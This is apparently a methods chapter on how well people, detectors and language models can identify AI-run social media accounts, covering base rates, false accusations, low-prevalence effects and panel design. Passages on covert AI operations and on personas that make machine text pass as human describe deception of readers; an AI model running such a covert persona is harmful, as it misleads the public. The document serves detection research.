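The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "AI" verdicts that are correct. It depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate p. AI accounts make up a share p of all accounts, and the judge flags a share H of them, so correct accusations make up pH of all accounts. Humans make up 1 − p, and the judge flags a share F of them, so wrong accusations make up (1 − p)F. Dividing the correct accusations by all accusations gives

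PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table applies it to two judges. The weak judge has the rates that Yan and colleagues measured for undisclosed teammates, and the strong judge is hypothetical.

| Base rate of AI accounts | PPV, weak judge (H = 0.317, F = 0.276) | PPV, strong judge (H = 0.95, F = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.5% | 96.0% |
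| 10% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 19.3% |

If 1% of accounts are AI-run, the weak judge correctly accuses 0.01 × 0.317 = 0.00317 of all accounts and wrongly accuses 0.99 × 0.276 = 0.27324. Only 1.1% of its accusations are right, hardly better than the 1% expected from accusing accounts at random. Among 10,000 accounts, the strong judge finds 95 of the 100 AI-run accounts but also accuses 396 people, so 19% of its accusations are right.

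A verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds that an account is AI by H/F, which is 1.15 for the weak judge and about 24 for the strong one. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so H/F must reach 99 for an accusation to be as likely right as wrong. A judge who catches 95% of AI accounts would need a false-alarm rate below 1% to reach that ratio. When AI accounts are rare, false alarms therefore matter more than misses. If the strong judge caught every AI account, the PPV would rise only from 19% to 20%, but halving the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise it to 32%.

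Accuracy is not a useful measure when AI-run accounts are rare. If 1% of accounts are AI-run, the strong judge is right about 96% of the time, but someone who calls every account human is right 99% of the time.

The relevant base rate is the share of AI-run accounts among those the judge sees. In the DartPost experiment, bots made up 26% of all accounts but more than half of those that participants reported. A moderator who looks only at reported accounts is therefore more likely to be looking at a bot than one who checks accounts at random. Researchers often don't know the base rate, and even Botometer, a well-known program for detecting bots, needs an assumed base rate to turn its scores into probabilities. A study should therefore report the PPV for several plausible base rates.

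### From the share flagged to the true share

The same arithmetic can run backwards, to estimate how many accounts are AI from how many the judges flag. The share flagged, q, consists of the correct and the wrong accusations:

q = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the strong judge flags 4.91% of the accounts in a forum, the corrected estimate of the share that are AI-run is (0.0491 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04) = 0.01, or one in 100. Without the correction, the estimate would be about one in 20.

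The correction is unreliable for weak judges because it divides by H − F, which is only 0.041 for the judges in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. When few accounts are AI-run, a small error in F is therefore multiplied by about 24 (1/0.041). If the true share is 1%, these judges flag 27.64% of all accounts. Researchers who measured F as 26.6% instead of 27.6% would then estimate that 20% of the accounts were AI-run, and researchers who measured it as 28.6% would estimate −31%, which is impossible.

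Errors of this size are likely. Yan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 24.8% to 30.7% for F and 28.3% to 35.3% for H. The intervals overlap, so the data don't rule out that H − F is zero, in which case the share flagged would be the same whatever the true share was. Collecting more verdicts from the forum would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the error rates.

The remedy is to measure both error rates on the population in question and to carry their uncertainty into the estimate. For a forum about local politics, that means taking known humans from the same forum, writing on the same topics, and known AI accounts of the kind that researchers expect to find there. Exposed networks such as the fox8 botnet can supply some of the AI accounts, although networks that somebody has caught may be easier to spot than the rest. If the verdicts are independent, the standard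 error of the estimate is approximately

SE(p) = √[q(1 − q)/n + p²H(1 − H)/a + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/b] / (H − F)

where n is the number of accounts screened, a the number of known AI accounts and b the number of known humans.

Suppose the strong judge screens 10,000 accounts, and researchers measured its error rates on 200 known AI accounts and 1,000 known humans. The estimate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval from −0.4% to 2.4%, so the forum might contain no AI accounts. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about F. Testing the judge on 10,000 known humans would narrow the interval to between 0.4% and 1.6%, while testing it on more known AI accounts would hardly change the interval. Researchers who want to estimate a small share should therefore put most of their effort into measuring the false-alarm rate. They should also report a negative estimate as it is, since rounding it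 up to zero hides how imprecise the method was.

### Rarity also changes the judges

These calculations assume that H and F stay the same when AI accounts become rarer. Psychologists have found that they often change. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

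*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people much more reluctant to report a target, shifting the criterion c by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). It did not significantly change d′. The true shift in c may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

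People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts, not only because their threshold changes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Someone scrolling through a feed after work may be even less attentive than a laboratory volunteer.

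#### Deepfakes and phishing emails

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, found the effect with deepfakes, videos in which AI has altered a person's face. They assigned about 180 people to each version of the test, showed them 100 short clips, and told them after each answer whether it was right. Participants caught 73.3% of the fakes when half the clips were fake, but only 54.8% when 20% were. Again, c rose and d′ did not change significantly.

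This shift is at least partly reasonable, since a judge who knows that fakes are rare should demand more evidence. With half the clips fake, participants wrongly called 28.1% of the real ones fake. At the same d′, the lower hit rate implies that this false-alarm rate fell to roughly 14%. In a feed with 20% fakes, about half of the clips called fake would then actually be fake, compared with 39% at the old rates.

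In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had participants process 300 emails in a simulated office job. Phishing attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The same could happen on a platform whose software removes the clumsiest AI accounts before moderators see them. But the experiment was small. According to the security company Kaspersky, it had 33 participants, all students, and at the 1% rate each of them received only three attacks.

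#### When rarity has the opposite effect

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found a shift in the other direction. They showed each of 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, as text, audio or video. Either four or 16 of the speeches were fabricated. Participants did not learn how many were fabricated, or whether their answers were right, until the end. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with participants who saw 16 fakes, those who saw four caught a share of the fakes that was 5.8 percentage points higher, but the share of real speeches they wrongly judged to be fake was also 7.2 points higher.

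Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. They seem to have widened their idea of blue to keep finding some. Someone who has not seen a suspicious account all day may likewise start to suspect an ordinary one.

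Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Josephs and colleagues gave it after every clip, which taught participants that fakes were rare, whereas Groh and colleagues gave none. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial made the low-prevalence effect considerably larger. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that when people don't know the prevalence in advance, feedback can determine which way low prevalence biases them.

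Social media users hardly ever learn whether an account was run by AI, and moderators seldom do. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake IDs, points out that such feedback is impossible in real screening, because nobody would need a screener if the answer were already known. Researchers therefore can't assume that the rarity of AI accounts makes moderators miss more of them, because it might instead make moderators accuse more people of being AI. A platform could find out which by slipping a few accounts of known origin into the moderators' queue.

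#### Majority votes and other remedies

Asking several judges and taking the majority verdict does not reliably remove the effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When told before each block that 10% of the images showed cancer, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they received no feedback during the main task. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the tendency most judges share. In the deepfake experiment, individuals still caught more than half of the rare fakes, and the accuracy of the majority verdict fell only from 84% to 82%.

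Epping and colleagues also tested remedies on a platform where 290 people labelled cell images for prize money. In all groups, 20% of the images that needed labels were cancerous. Participants got feedback on the other third of the images, which had known answers. When 20% of these were also cancerous, participants missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells that needed labels. Raising the share to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. With AI accounts, that would mean catching more of them but also wrongly accusing more people, and when AI accounts are rare, the added false accusations would usually outweigh the added catches.

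Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers worked better. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each participant's tendency to guess too high or too low, averaged nine answers per image, and corrected the average in the same way. This method missed about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and had about 3% false alarms. Moderators could do something similar if someone can supply enough accounts whose origin is certain.

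### Choosing the share and deciding whether to announce it

If participants know that half the accounts are AI, they may try to answer "AI" about half the time. This helps a study of d′ because it reduces differences in how readily people accuse, but it makes the pass rate artificial because users of real platforms have no such quota. Announcing a share of 1% is also unrealistic, and the students who knew that 10% of their images showed cancer missed half of the cases. If researchers announce nothing, participants will guess, and in a test about AI they may well assume that half the accounts are fake. The researchers should then ask at the end what share each person expected.

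A study with a realistically small share of AI accounts needs many more verdicts. To collect 500 verdicts on AI accounts, it needs 1,000 verdicts in total if half the accounts are AI, 5,000 if 10% are, and 50,000 if 1% are. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing, says that its even mix of phishing and legitimate emails was unrealistic, and that a realistic mix would have required participants to assess far more emails.

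A practical compromise is to randomly assign participants to judge a set of accounts that is either 50% or 10% AI-run, without telling them the share or giving feedback. If H and F are similar in both groups, using them to calculate the PPV at 1% is reasonable, though still an extrapolation. If they differ, the results at 10% are the better guide. A study large enough to use a share of 1% should spread the AI accounts over many participants. For example, 1,000 people could judge 50 accounts each, and most would see one AI account or none.

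Every report should give the true share of AI in the test, what participants were told about it, and whether they received feedback. Groh and colleagues set a good example by listing all three for each of their five experiments in one table. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low hit rate means that the AI was convincing or that the judges expected to find little of it. A PPV calculated from the test itself should be labeled as such, because the researchers chose the base rate. The strong judge's PPV of 96% in an even mix would fall to 2.3% on a platform where one account in 1,000 is AI-run.

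### People wrongly accused of being AI

When AI accounts are rare, most of the accounts that an unreliable test flags will belong to humans. PsyPost's *experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a small-scale example, in which participants saw one deepfake among several genuine videos. Even after a warning, 78.4% failed to identify the deepfake, and people were more likely to pick a genuine video as the fake than to pick the deepfake. Guessing would also produce more wrong picks than right ones, because most of the videos were genuine.

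If banning a real person is again three times as bad as missing an AI account, a moderator should ban an account only when it is more than 75% likely to be AI. An account flagged by even the strong judge falls just short of that likelihood when 10% of accounts are AI-run, and far short when 1% are. With 100 AI accounts among 10,000, banning every account the strong judge flags would do 1,193 points of harm: three for each of the 396 people banned and one for each of the five AI accounts missed. Banning nobody would do only 100 points of harm.

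A flag can still justify a closer look. If a second judge with the same error rates examined the 491 flagged accounts, it would flag about 90 AI accounts and 16 people, so 85% of the accounts flagged twice would be AI-run. This works only if the second judge's mistakes are independent of the first's. Two moderators who both distrust stiff prose will accuse the same people, so the second check should use different evidence, such as login records.

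#### Accusations in book reviews

People also make such accusations unprompted outside the laboratory. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model scored each review for suspicion of AI authorship and flagged 38 of them (4.4%), two of which did not mention AI. The sample consisted of critical reviews, mostly those that Amazon ranked as most helpful, so the 4.4% describes prominent complaints rather than readers in general.

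Suspicion was far more common for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews, or 35%) than for books about gardening (5.7%) or American history (0.8%). AI may have written more of the books about AI, but the subject also seems to prompt reviewers to suspect it. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% for non-technical books. A human author can therefore be more likely to be accused because of the topic alone, which is another reason to measure F separately for each population.

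Seven of the 36 reviews that accused a book gave no evidence. Others cited bad grammar, although the frequent ChatGPT users in the test of 60 articles treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI. If both count as evidence, almost any writer could be accused. Some reviewers had stronger grounds, such as an author who did not seem to exist or pictures that looked AI-generated. Four of the eight books that drew two or more accusations also had this kind of evidence against them.

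The study could establish who was right in only two cases. Two reviewers each accused a book published years before ChatGPT, one in 2018 and the other in 2019, so Dibia could conclude that both accusations were false. No available method can settle the question for the other books, including detection programs, whose hit rate depends on how the text was produced. Dibia cites a study of literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of text from ordinary prompts but only 3% from a model trained further on a particular author's books. Nobody knows H or F for these reviewers, and the Rogan-Gladen correction needs both, so the 4.4% can't be converted into a share of AI-written books.

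The older books allow a rough estimate of F. Dibia's counts imply that 223 of the reviews were of books published before 2023, and the two false accusations are just under 1% of these. The real rate is probably higher, since some of the reviews must date from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone would have accused a book of being AI-written. Researchers could get a better estimate for social media by asking people today to judge posts from before late 2022, with the dates removed, since almost every accusation would then be a false alarm.

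## Finding out whether the judge or the text is at fault

A d′ near zero may mean that the AI texts no longer differ from human ones in any way a judge could use, or that they still differ and the judge is missing it. Both cases produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, so scores from one group of judges cannot distinguish them.

Which explanation is true determines whether a covert operation can be exposed from its text. Suppose the 30 accounts that oppose the tram line fool every resident. If their comments share some regularity that residents overlook, such as unusually dense punctuation, a better-trained moderator or a program can still expose them, even years later if the platform has kept the posts. If the comments contain no such regularity, no reader will ever do better than guessing, and investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as login records.

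### What the text contains and what the judge uses

Zhao and colleagues separate the two explanations in *Beyond pass or fail* with two terms from neuroscience. Encoding is how much a text reveals about who wrote it, and readout is how well a particular judge uses that information. For example, if AI comments contain half as many spelling mistakes as human ones, the texts encode their origin, but a judge who looks only at politeness fails to read it out.

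The texts in their experiment were answers about eight short stories from a psychology test. In each story a character lies, jokes or misunderstands something, and the reader has to explain what is going on. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the AI by its mistakes. They paired 119 human answers with answers by GPT-4, and 120 with answers by GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people saw one story with one pair of answers. Some were asked to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. Each model also judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

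The published scores are z(H) − z(F), without the division by √2 that a forced choice requires. The last column gives the scores after that division, so they can be compared with d′ for single texts.

| Judge | AI answers by | d′, picking the AI | d′, picking the human | Both divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.96 and 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 0.56 and −0.78 |
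| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.54 and 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 1.48 and 1.42 |

People were right roughly three quarters of the time against GPT-4. Against GPT-5, they were right about two thirds of the time when picking the AI and 55% of the time when picking the human. GPT-5 did better as a judge than its scores suggest. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only eight verdicts per task, and corrected for extreme rates, so even a judge who made no mistakes would have scored only 2.56. A score of about 2.0 corresponds to roughly nine correct choices in ten.

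The researchers measured encoding by training a simple classifier on 12 features of the answers, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It picked out the human answer in 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 87.5% to 97.5%). GPT-5's answers contained less information that could identify them, which explains some of the decline in people's scores, but still far more than people used.

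A second set of classifiers, which predicted the judges' choices, showed which clues people had relied on. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and people correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers no longer differed in length, but people still relied on it and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become the better clues. Frequent chatbot users had stopped relying on length when asked to pick the AI, and they scored higher on that task. Much of the judges' failure against GPT-5 therefore seems to come from outdated knowledge, which they can update.

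Answers about stories differ from political posts, however. They respond to a set question, take no side, and give their writers no reason to mention a street, a grudge or last night's council meeting. The models were also not told to sound human, as an operator would certainly tell them to, so the 92.5% is probably too high for a covert account. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the classifier learned from labelled answers to the same eight stories, while each person saw one pair without feedback. Still, Yan and colleagues found the same gap with undisclosed teammates in live conversation, where a program identified agents that people could not.

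If a classifier can tell human and model texts apart on examples it has not seen, the texts must differ. Failure does not show that they are the same, because they may differ in ways that the classifier's features do not cover.

### Readers with experience of AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people who were already good at spotting machine-written text. They hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*, and a language model wrote the other half from matching headlines.

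Four of the freelancers never used language models, or never used them for writing. They caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI (d′ of about 0.1). The other five regularly used the models for work such as editing and copywriting. Without any training or feedback, they caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and misjudged 3.3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 and the experienced ones at 4.39, so self-reported confidence is a poor way to identify good judges.

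The experienced five then read four more sets of 60 articles, in which the AI articles were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. In two of these sets, the researchers had tried to disguise the AI articles. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong only once, when they took an AI article for human. They mistook none of the 150 human articles for AI. That excellent record is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, if 1% of articles were AI-written, two out of three accusations would be wrong.

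Individual experts were less dependable than the group. One caught only 16.7% of the undisguised o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because that reader took informal language as a sign of a human author. Another mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude set for AI-generated ones. The group did well because its members looked at different things, such as the names in an article, the way it flowed or whether the quotations sounded natural. Their majority vote caught all 30 disguised articles, compared with the roughly 97% expected if their errors had been independent.

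#### What later studies found

Five people are a small sample for a general claim, and the models whose text they judged date from 2024. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also supports the claim. In that study, 19 native speakers, all researchers or practitioners who worked with language models, judged texts in nine languages with an average accuracy of 87.6%.

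In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters read survey answers to find respondents who had used a language model. The study's separate detection rules also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The researchers attributed this success mainly to respondents not trying to hide their use of a model, so it is weak evidence about operators who do try.

Other results are less encouraging. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Fiedler and Döpke in which experts did only slightly better than chance and found professional-level AI text especially hard to classify. It also cites a survey by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers judged the authorship of research abstracts no better than chance. Peer reviewers' expertise in their subject does not necessarily make them good at recognizing AI text.

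Frequent chatbot use is not a reliable qualification either. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, it improved d′ in only one of the four combinations of model and task. Asking a chatbot for recipes every day does not give someone the same practice as editing its drafts for a living. Researchers who want experienced judges should recruit people who do such editing, test them on texts of known origin, and then score them on different texts, because a few people could pass the first test by luck.

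#### Long articles and short posts

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, where there is good reason to expect worse results. Wang and colleagues found 92.7% accuracy on Arabic news in the larger of two tests, but 50.1% on 900 short Arabic tweets. The news articles came in pairs, which makes the task easier, but 92.7% on pairs corresponds to about 85% on single texts, so the format explains only a small part of the gap. The tweets' four dialects may explain some of the rest, and only one person judged the tweets.

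A longer text gives its author more chances to leave a clue. Suppose every 25 words supply one independent clue with a d′ of 0.5. An unbiased judge would be right about 60% of the time on a 25-word post. A 750-word article contains 30 such clues, and combining them multiplies d′ by √30, to 2.7, and raises accuracy to about 91%. Real clues overlap, so the true gain is smaller.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock measured something similar with programs as the judges. EditLens, a detector trained on English, had an AUC of 0.99 on German textbook summaries, 0.73 on segments of newspaper articles and 0.57 on chat messages cut to 25 words. But a classifier trained on the word frequencies of the chat messages reached a d′ of 1.73. A judge who has learned what to look for in that kind of text can therefore tell a good deal from even 25 words.

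An account with 400 short comments contains as much text as a dozen articles. A study that shows experts one comment at a time may therefore greatly underestimate what they could tell from the whole profile.

### Pooling many weak judges

The square-root rule applies to judges as well as to clues. Suppose each judge's impression of an account combines a faint true signal with a random error of their own. Averaging the impressions of n judges leaves the signal unchanged but divides the spread of the errors by √n, so d′ grows by the same factor. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.12, so reaching a d′ of 1 would take (1/0.12)², or about 70, such judges.

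Yes-or-no verdicts contain less information than graded impressions, so with simple votes the number of judges needed rises to about 110, even if they are unbiased. The usual majority rule would also fail. Those participants judged 32% of AI teammates and 28% of human teammates to be AI, so a majority of 70 similar people would almost never vote "AI". A researcher would instead have to treat an account as AI when more than about 30% of judges say so, and use accounts of known origin to find that cut-off.

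The greater difficulty is that people make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, the pool's score is

pooled d′ = d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

If each judge has a d′ of 0.12 and ρ is only 0.05, pooling 70 judges gives a d′ of 0.48, and no number of judges could raise it above 0.54. A pooled d′ of 1 is possible only if ρ is below about 0.014, which is unlikely when readers share false beliefs about AI writing, as they did in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.

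#### A year of r/RealOrAI

The Reddit forum r/RealOrAI provides a test of pooling outside the laboratory, although with pictures, videos and sound instead of text. A member posts an item and others argue about whether it is real. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer, sends it privately to the forum's bot, and lets the others guess. After 12 hours, the bot publishes a score that summarises the comments. Elmas (2026) compared this score with the submitter's answer for 285 posts in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*.

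The community was right about 72.3% of them. It correctly identified 95 of 119 AI items but mistook 55 of 166 real ones for AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of −0.20. Its members were more inclined to answer "AI" than "real", unlike participants in most text tests. They had come to a forum about fakes, and submitters probably chose items they expected to be hard to judge. The figures also depend on submitters' honesty, and only 329 of 898 such posts had a recorded answer.

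The community grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. Its hit rate seems to have risen at a similar pace, though that trend just missed statistical significance, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

Pooling helped only when enough people gave reasons. Elmas counted the verdicts in comments that explained themselves and took the majority for each post.

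| Explained verdicts per post | Posts | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2 (in agreement) | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

With three commenters, the shared suspicion easily produced a two-to-one vote against a real item. The 85% is encouraging, but it comes from 27 posts, and easy items may attract more explanations. The commenters could also read one another's arguments, so their verdicts were not independent.

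Reading one another's comments may have helped in a different way. Only 3.9% of individual comments cited a source that traced the item's origin, compared with 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole threads. Elmas interprets this as the community selecting its best evidence. But much of the increase could come from threads containing several comments. If each comment had a 3.9% chance of citing such a source, a thread of six would contain at least one about 21% of the time. Either way, one person who finds the original photograph can settle a question that averaging people's judgments would not. In the tram dispute, a resident who knows that the bakery is on another street would be more useful than 70 people guessing from the prose.

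### Programs and language models as judges

An automated judge may make different mistakes from a human one, which is why La Gatta and colleagues gained a little by combining the two. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing tests. The judges read each pair of transcripts and had to say which conversation was with the person.

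GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89.4% of the time when it read only the messages of the person or machine being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The people who had held the conversations judged 54.6% of the same pairs correctly. The persona instructions explain most of the difference between the judges.

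| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Original human judges | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Giving the machine a persona misled both the people and the language models judging it, but GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. The conversations in which people most often mistook the machine for the human were therefore still recognisable as machine-written, and the judges missed the evidence in the text.

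GPTZero also had a weakness. It was right in only 59.0% of the pairs with the old chatbot ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. ELIZA's canned replies are obviously mechanical but do not resemble a language model's output. A study that used only one kind of automated judge would have missed one of the two weaknesses.

A platform could not expect to reach the 89.4%, because GPTZero's accuracy was 77.4% when it had to classify conversations one at a time. The judges were also newer than the machines they judged and may have learned from those machines' published output. The original judges asked probing questions, so the transcripts may contain more evidence than ordinary conversation does. Hager and colleagues also show how much the choice of classifier matters. One that used only word frequencies scored 47.0% on these conversations, and a researcher who tried only that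 classifier would have concluded that the texts contained no evidence.

Recent language models are very good at detecting AI text when the texts are longer and written without a persona. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, typically of 150 to 300 words. The models from 2023 and early 2024 missed more than 80% of the AI texts, and those from 2024–25 wrongly labelled 36.5% of the human texts as AI. The eight models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, and they detected 86.6% of texts by models of their own generation. If 1% of the texts were AI-written, about four in five of the texts they flagged would still be human. The human texts came from a public collection, so some of the judges may have been trained on them.

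Yuan and colleagues found no general advantage for models in recognising their own writing. Four models did significantly better on their own texts than on texts by other models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse. An investigator can therefore choose a judge without guessing which model an operator used.

#### Knowing and answering

Researchers have to infer readout from people's choices, but if they can inspect a language model's internal states, they can check directly whether it registers a difference that its answer doesn't reflect. Laubrock did this with six open models, testing both the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and the assistant that developers made from it by further training (post-training).

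Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the 25-word chat messages and 2.66 for the newspaper segments. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and some were clearly below it. The assistant version of Qwen3 8B, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. On average, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56).

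These were small models, but larger ones also had trouble with short informal messages. In a pilot, Laubrock gave the same chat messages to four commercial models, two of which had written the AI messages. None identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could distinguish AI messages from human ones much better than its yes-or-no answers suggested. Researchers should therefore collect a graded score from a machine judge and set the cut-off themselves.

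They should also test the judge on the kind of text in question, because good results on articles don't show that it can judge comments. A classifier trained on the newspaper segments tended to rate the human chat messages as more AI-like than the AI ones (d′ of about −0.5), because features typical of AI writing in newspapers can be typical of human writing in chats. When Laubrock trained a model on nearly 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, it got better at judging newspapers and textbooks but began to confuse human and AI chats with each other more often than not.

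A model's explanations are weak evidence of how it reached its verdicts. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 described detailed, readable answers as typical of AI, although it tended to judge answers with those qualities as human. If a moderator gives a banned user the model's reasons, those reasons may not have affected the verdict in the way the model described.

#### Telling the machine how common AI texts are

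Laubrock tested whether a language model allows for the base rate when its instructions include it, by adding a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds that a text is AI from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for any given text by 16.

The base models reacted too weakly, multiplying the odds by 1.2 to 4. After post-training, five of the six reacted too strongly, with factors from about 40 to more than 50,000, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still reacted too weakly. The effect also depended on wording. For one model, naming the human share first instead of the AI share roughly halved the shift in log-odds. Calculating these factors assumes that a model's preference for one answer is a true probability, which it may not be. Post-trained models also tend to give more extreme preferences in general.

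The stated base rate mainly moved c, as signal detection theory predicts, while d′ changed by 0.14 on average in no consistent direction. A model told the base rate is therefore about as skilled as before, but its hit and false-alarm rates change in ways that are hard to predict. It is safer to leave the base rate out of the instructions, measure H and F with the exact wording the study will use, and apply Bayes' rule afterwards.

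### Choosing a panel

To find out why an AI text passes, researchers should give the same items to ordinary users, experienced users and at least one automated judge. If each group judges different items, a difference in scores may come from the items.

1. Collect AI and human texts of known origin from the same kind of platform, matched for topic, political side and length. If the claim is about accounts, show whole histories.
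2. Recruit ordinary users from the people the operation would target. Their pass rates show whether it would fool its audience.
3. Recruit at least five people who regularly write or edit with language models, and screen them on separate texts. Report each person's d′ as well as the pooled result, because one expert may fail completely on a new model.
4. Add a statistical detector and, if possible, a recent language model, since they have different blind spots. Set their cut-offs on separate texts of the same type.
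5. Include some AI texts that each judge ought to recognise, such as unedited output from an older model. They serve the same purpose as ELIZA in the three-party tests.

The pattern of scores then suggests where the fault lies.

| Ordinary users | Experienced users | Automated judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Well above | Well above | The texts differ, and ordinary users miss it |
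| Near chance | Near chance | Well above | The texts differ in ways that people do not notice |
| Near chance | Well above | Near chance | The program does not suit this type of text |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The texts may not differ, or the whole panel misses it |

When only the program succeeds, researchers should check that it is not relying on a quirk of the sample, such as all the AI texts coming from one prompt. Researchers who try ten detectors and report the best should choose it using half of the items and score it on the other half, or luck will inflate the result.

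If the whole panel scores near chance, and an equivalence test confirms it, the researchers can say that these judges could not tell these texts apart. They should keep the texts, because a newer judge may find differences that the first panel missed. GPT-4 was worse than people at picking out its own answers, but GPT-5 was much better than people.

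## What earlier bot detection on social media teaches

Researchers were judging whole accounts for years before language models began to run them. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) dates the first work on social bots to 2010. Most of the research concerned Twitter, which let researchers download its data for free until 2023. Researchers usually tried to decide, one account at a time, whether a person or a program ran it. Their work led to a long dispute about whether they had found bots at all, and the arguments on both sides apply to tests of AI-run accounts.

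### From hand labels to a bot score

Bot detection programs were trained on accounts already labeled "bot" or "human", usually by researchers or paid workers who had read the profile and posts. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) also describes shortcuts. Some researchers labeled accounts as bots because they had posted links to known malicious sites, or as human because they belonged to celebrities or had solved a CAPTCHA. One large dataset left out accounts on which annotators disagreed too much, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Annotators often agree with one another, but Hays and colleagues found no solid evidence that their labels are correct.

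The best-known program trained on such labels is Botometer, which a team at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. The paper *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) reports that the program soon served over a million requests. It worked in five steps, and *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) describes most of them.

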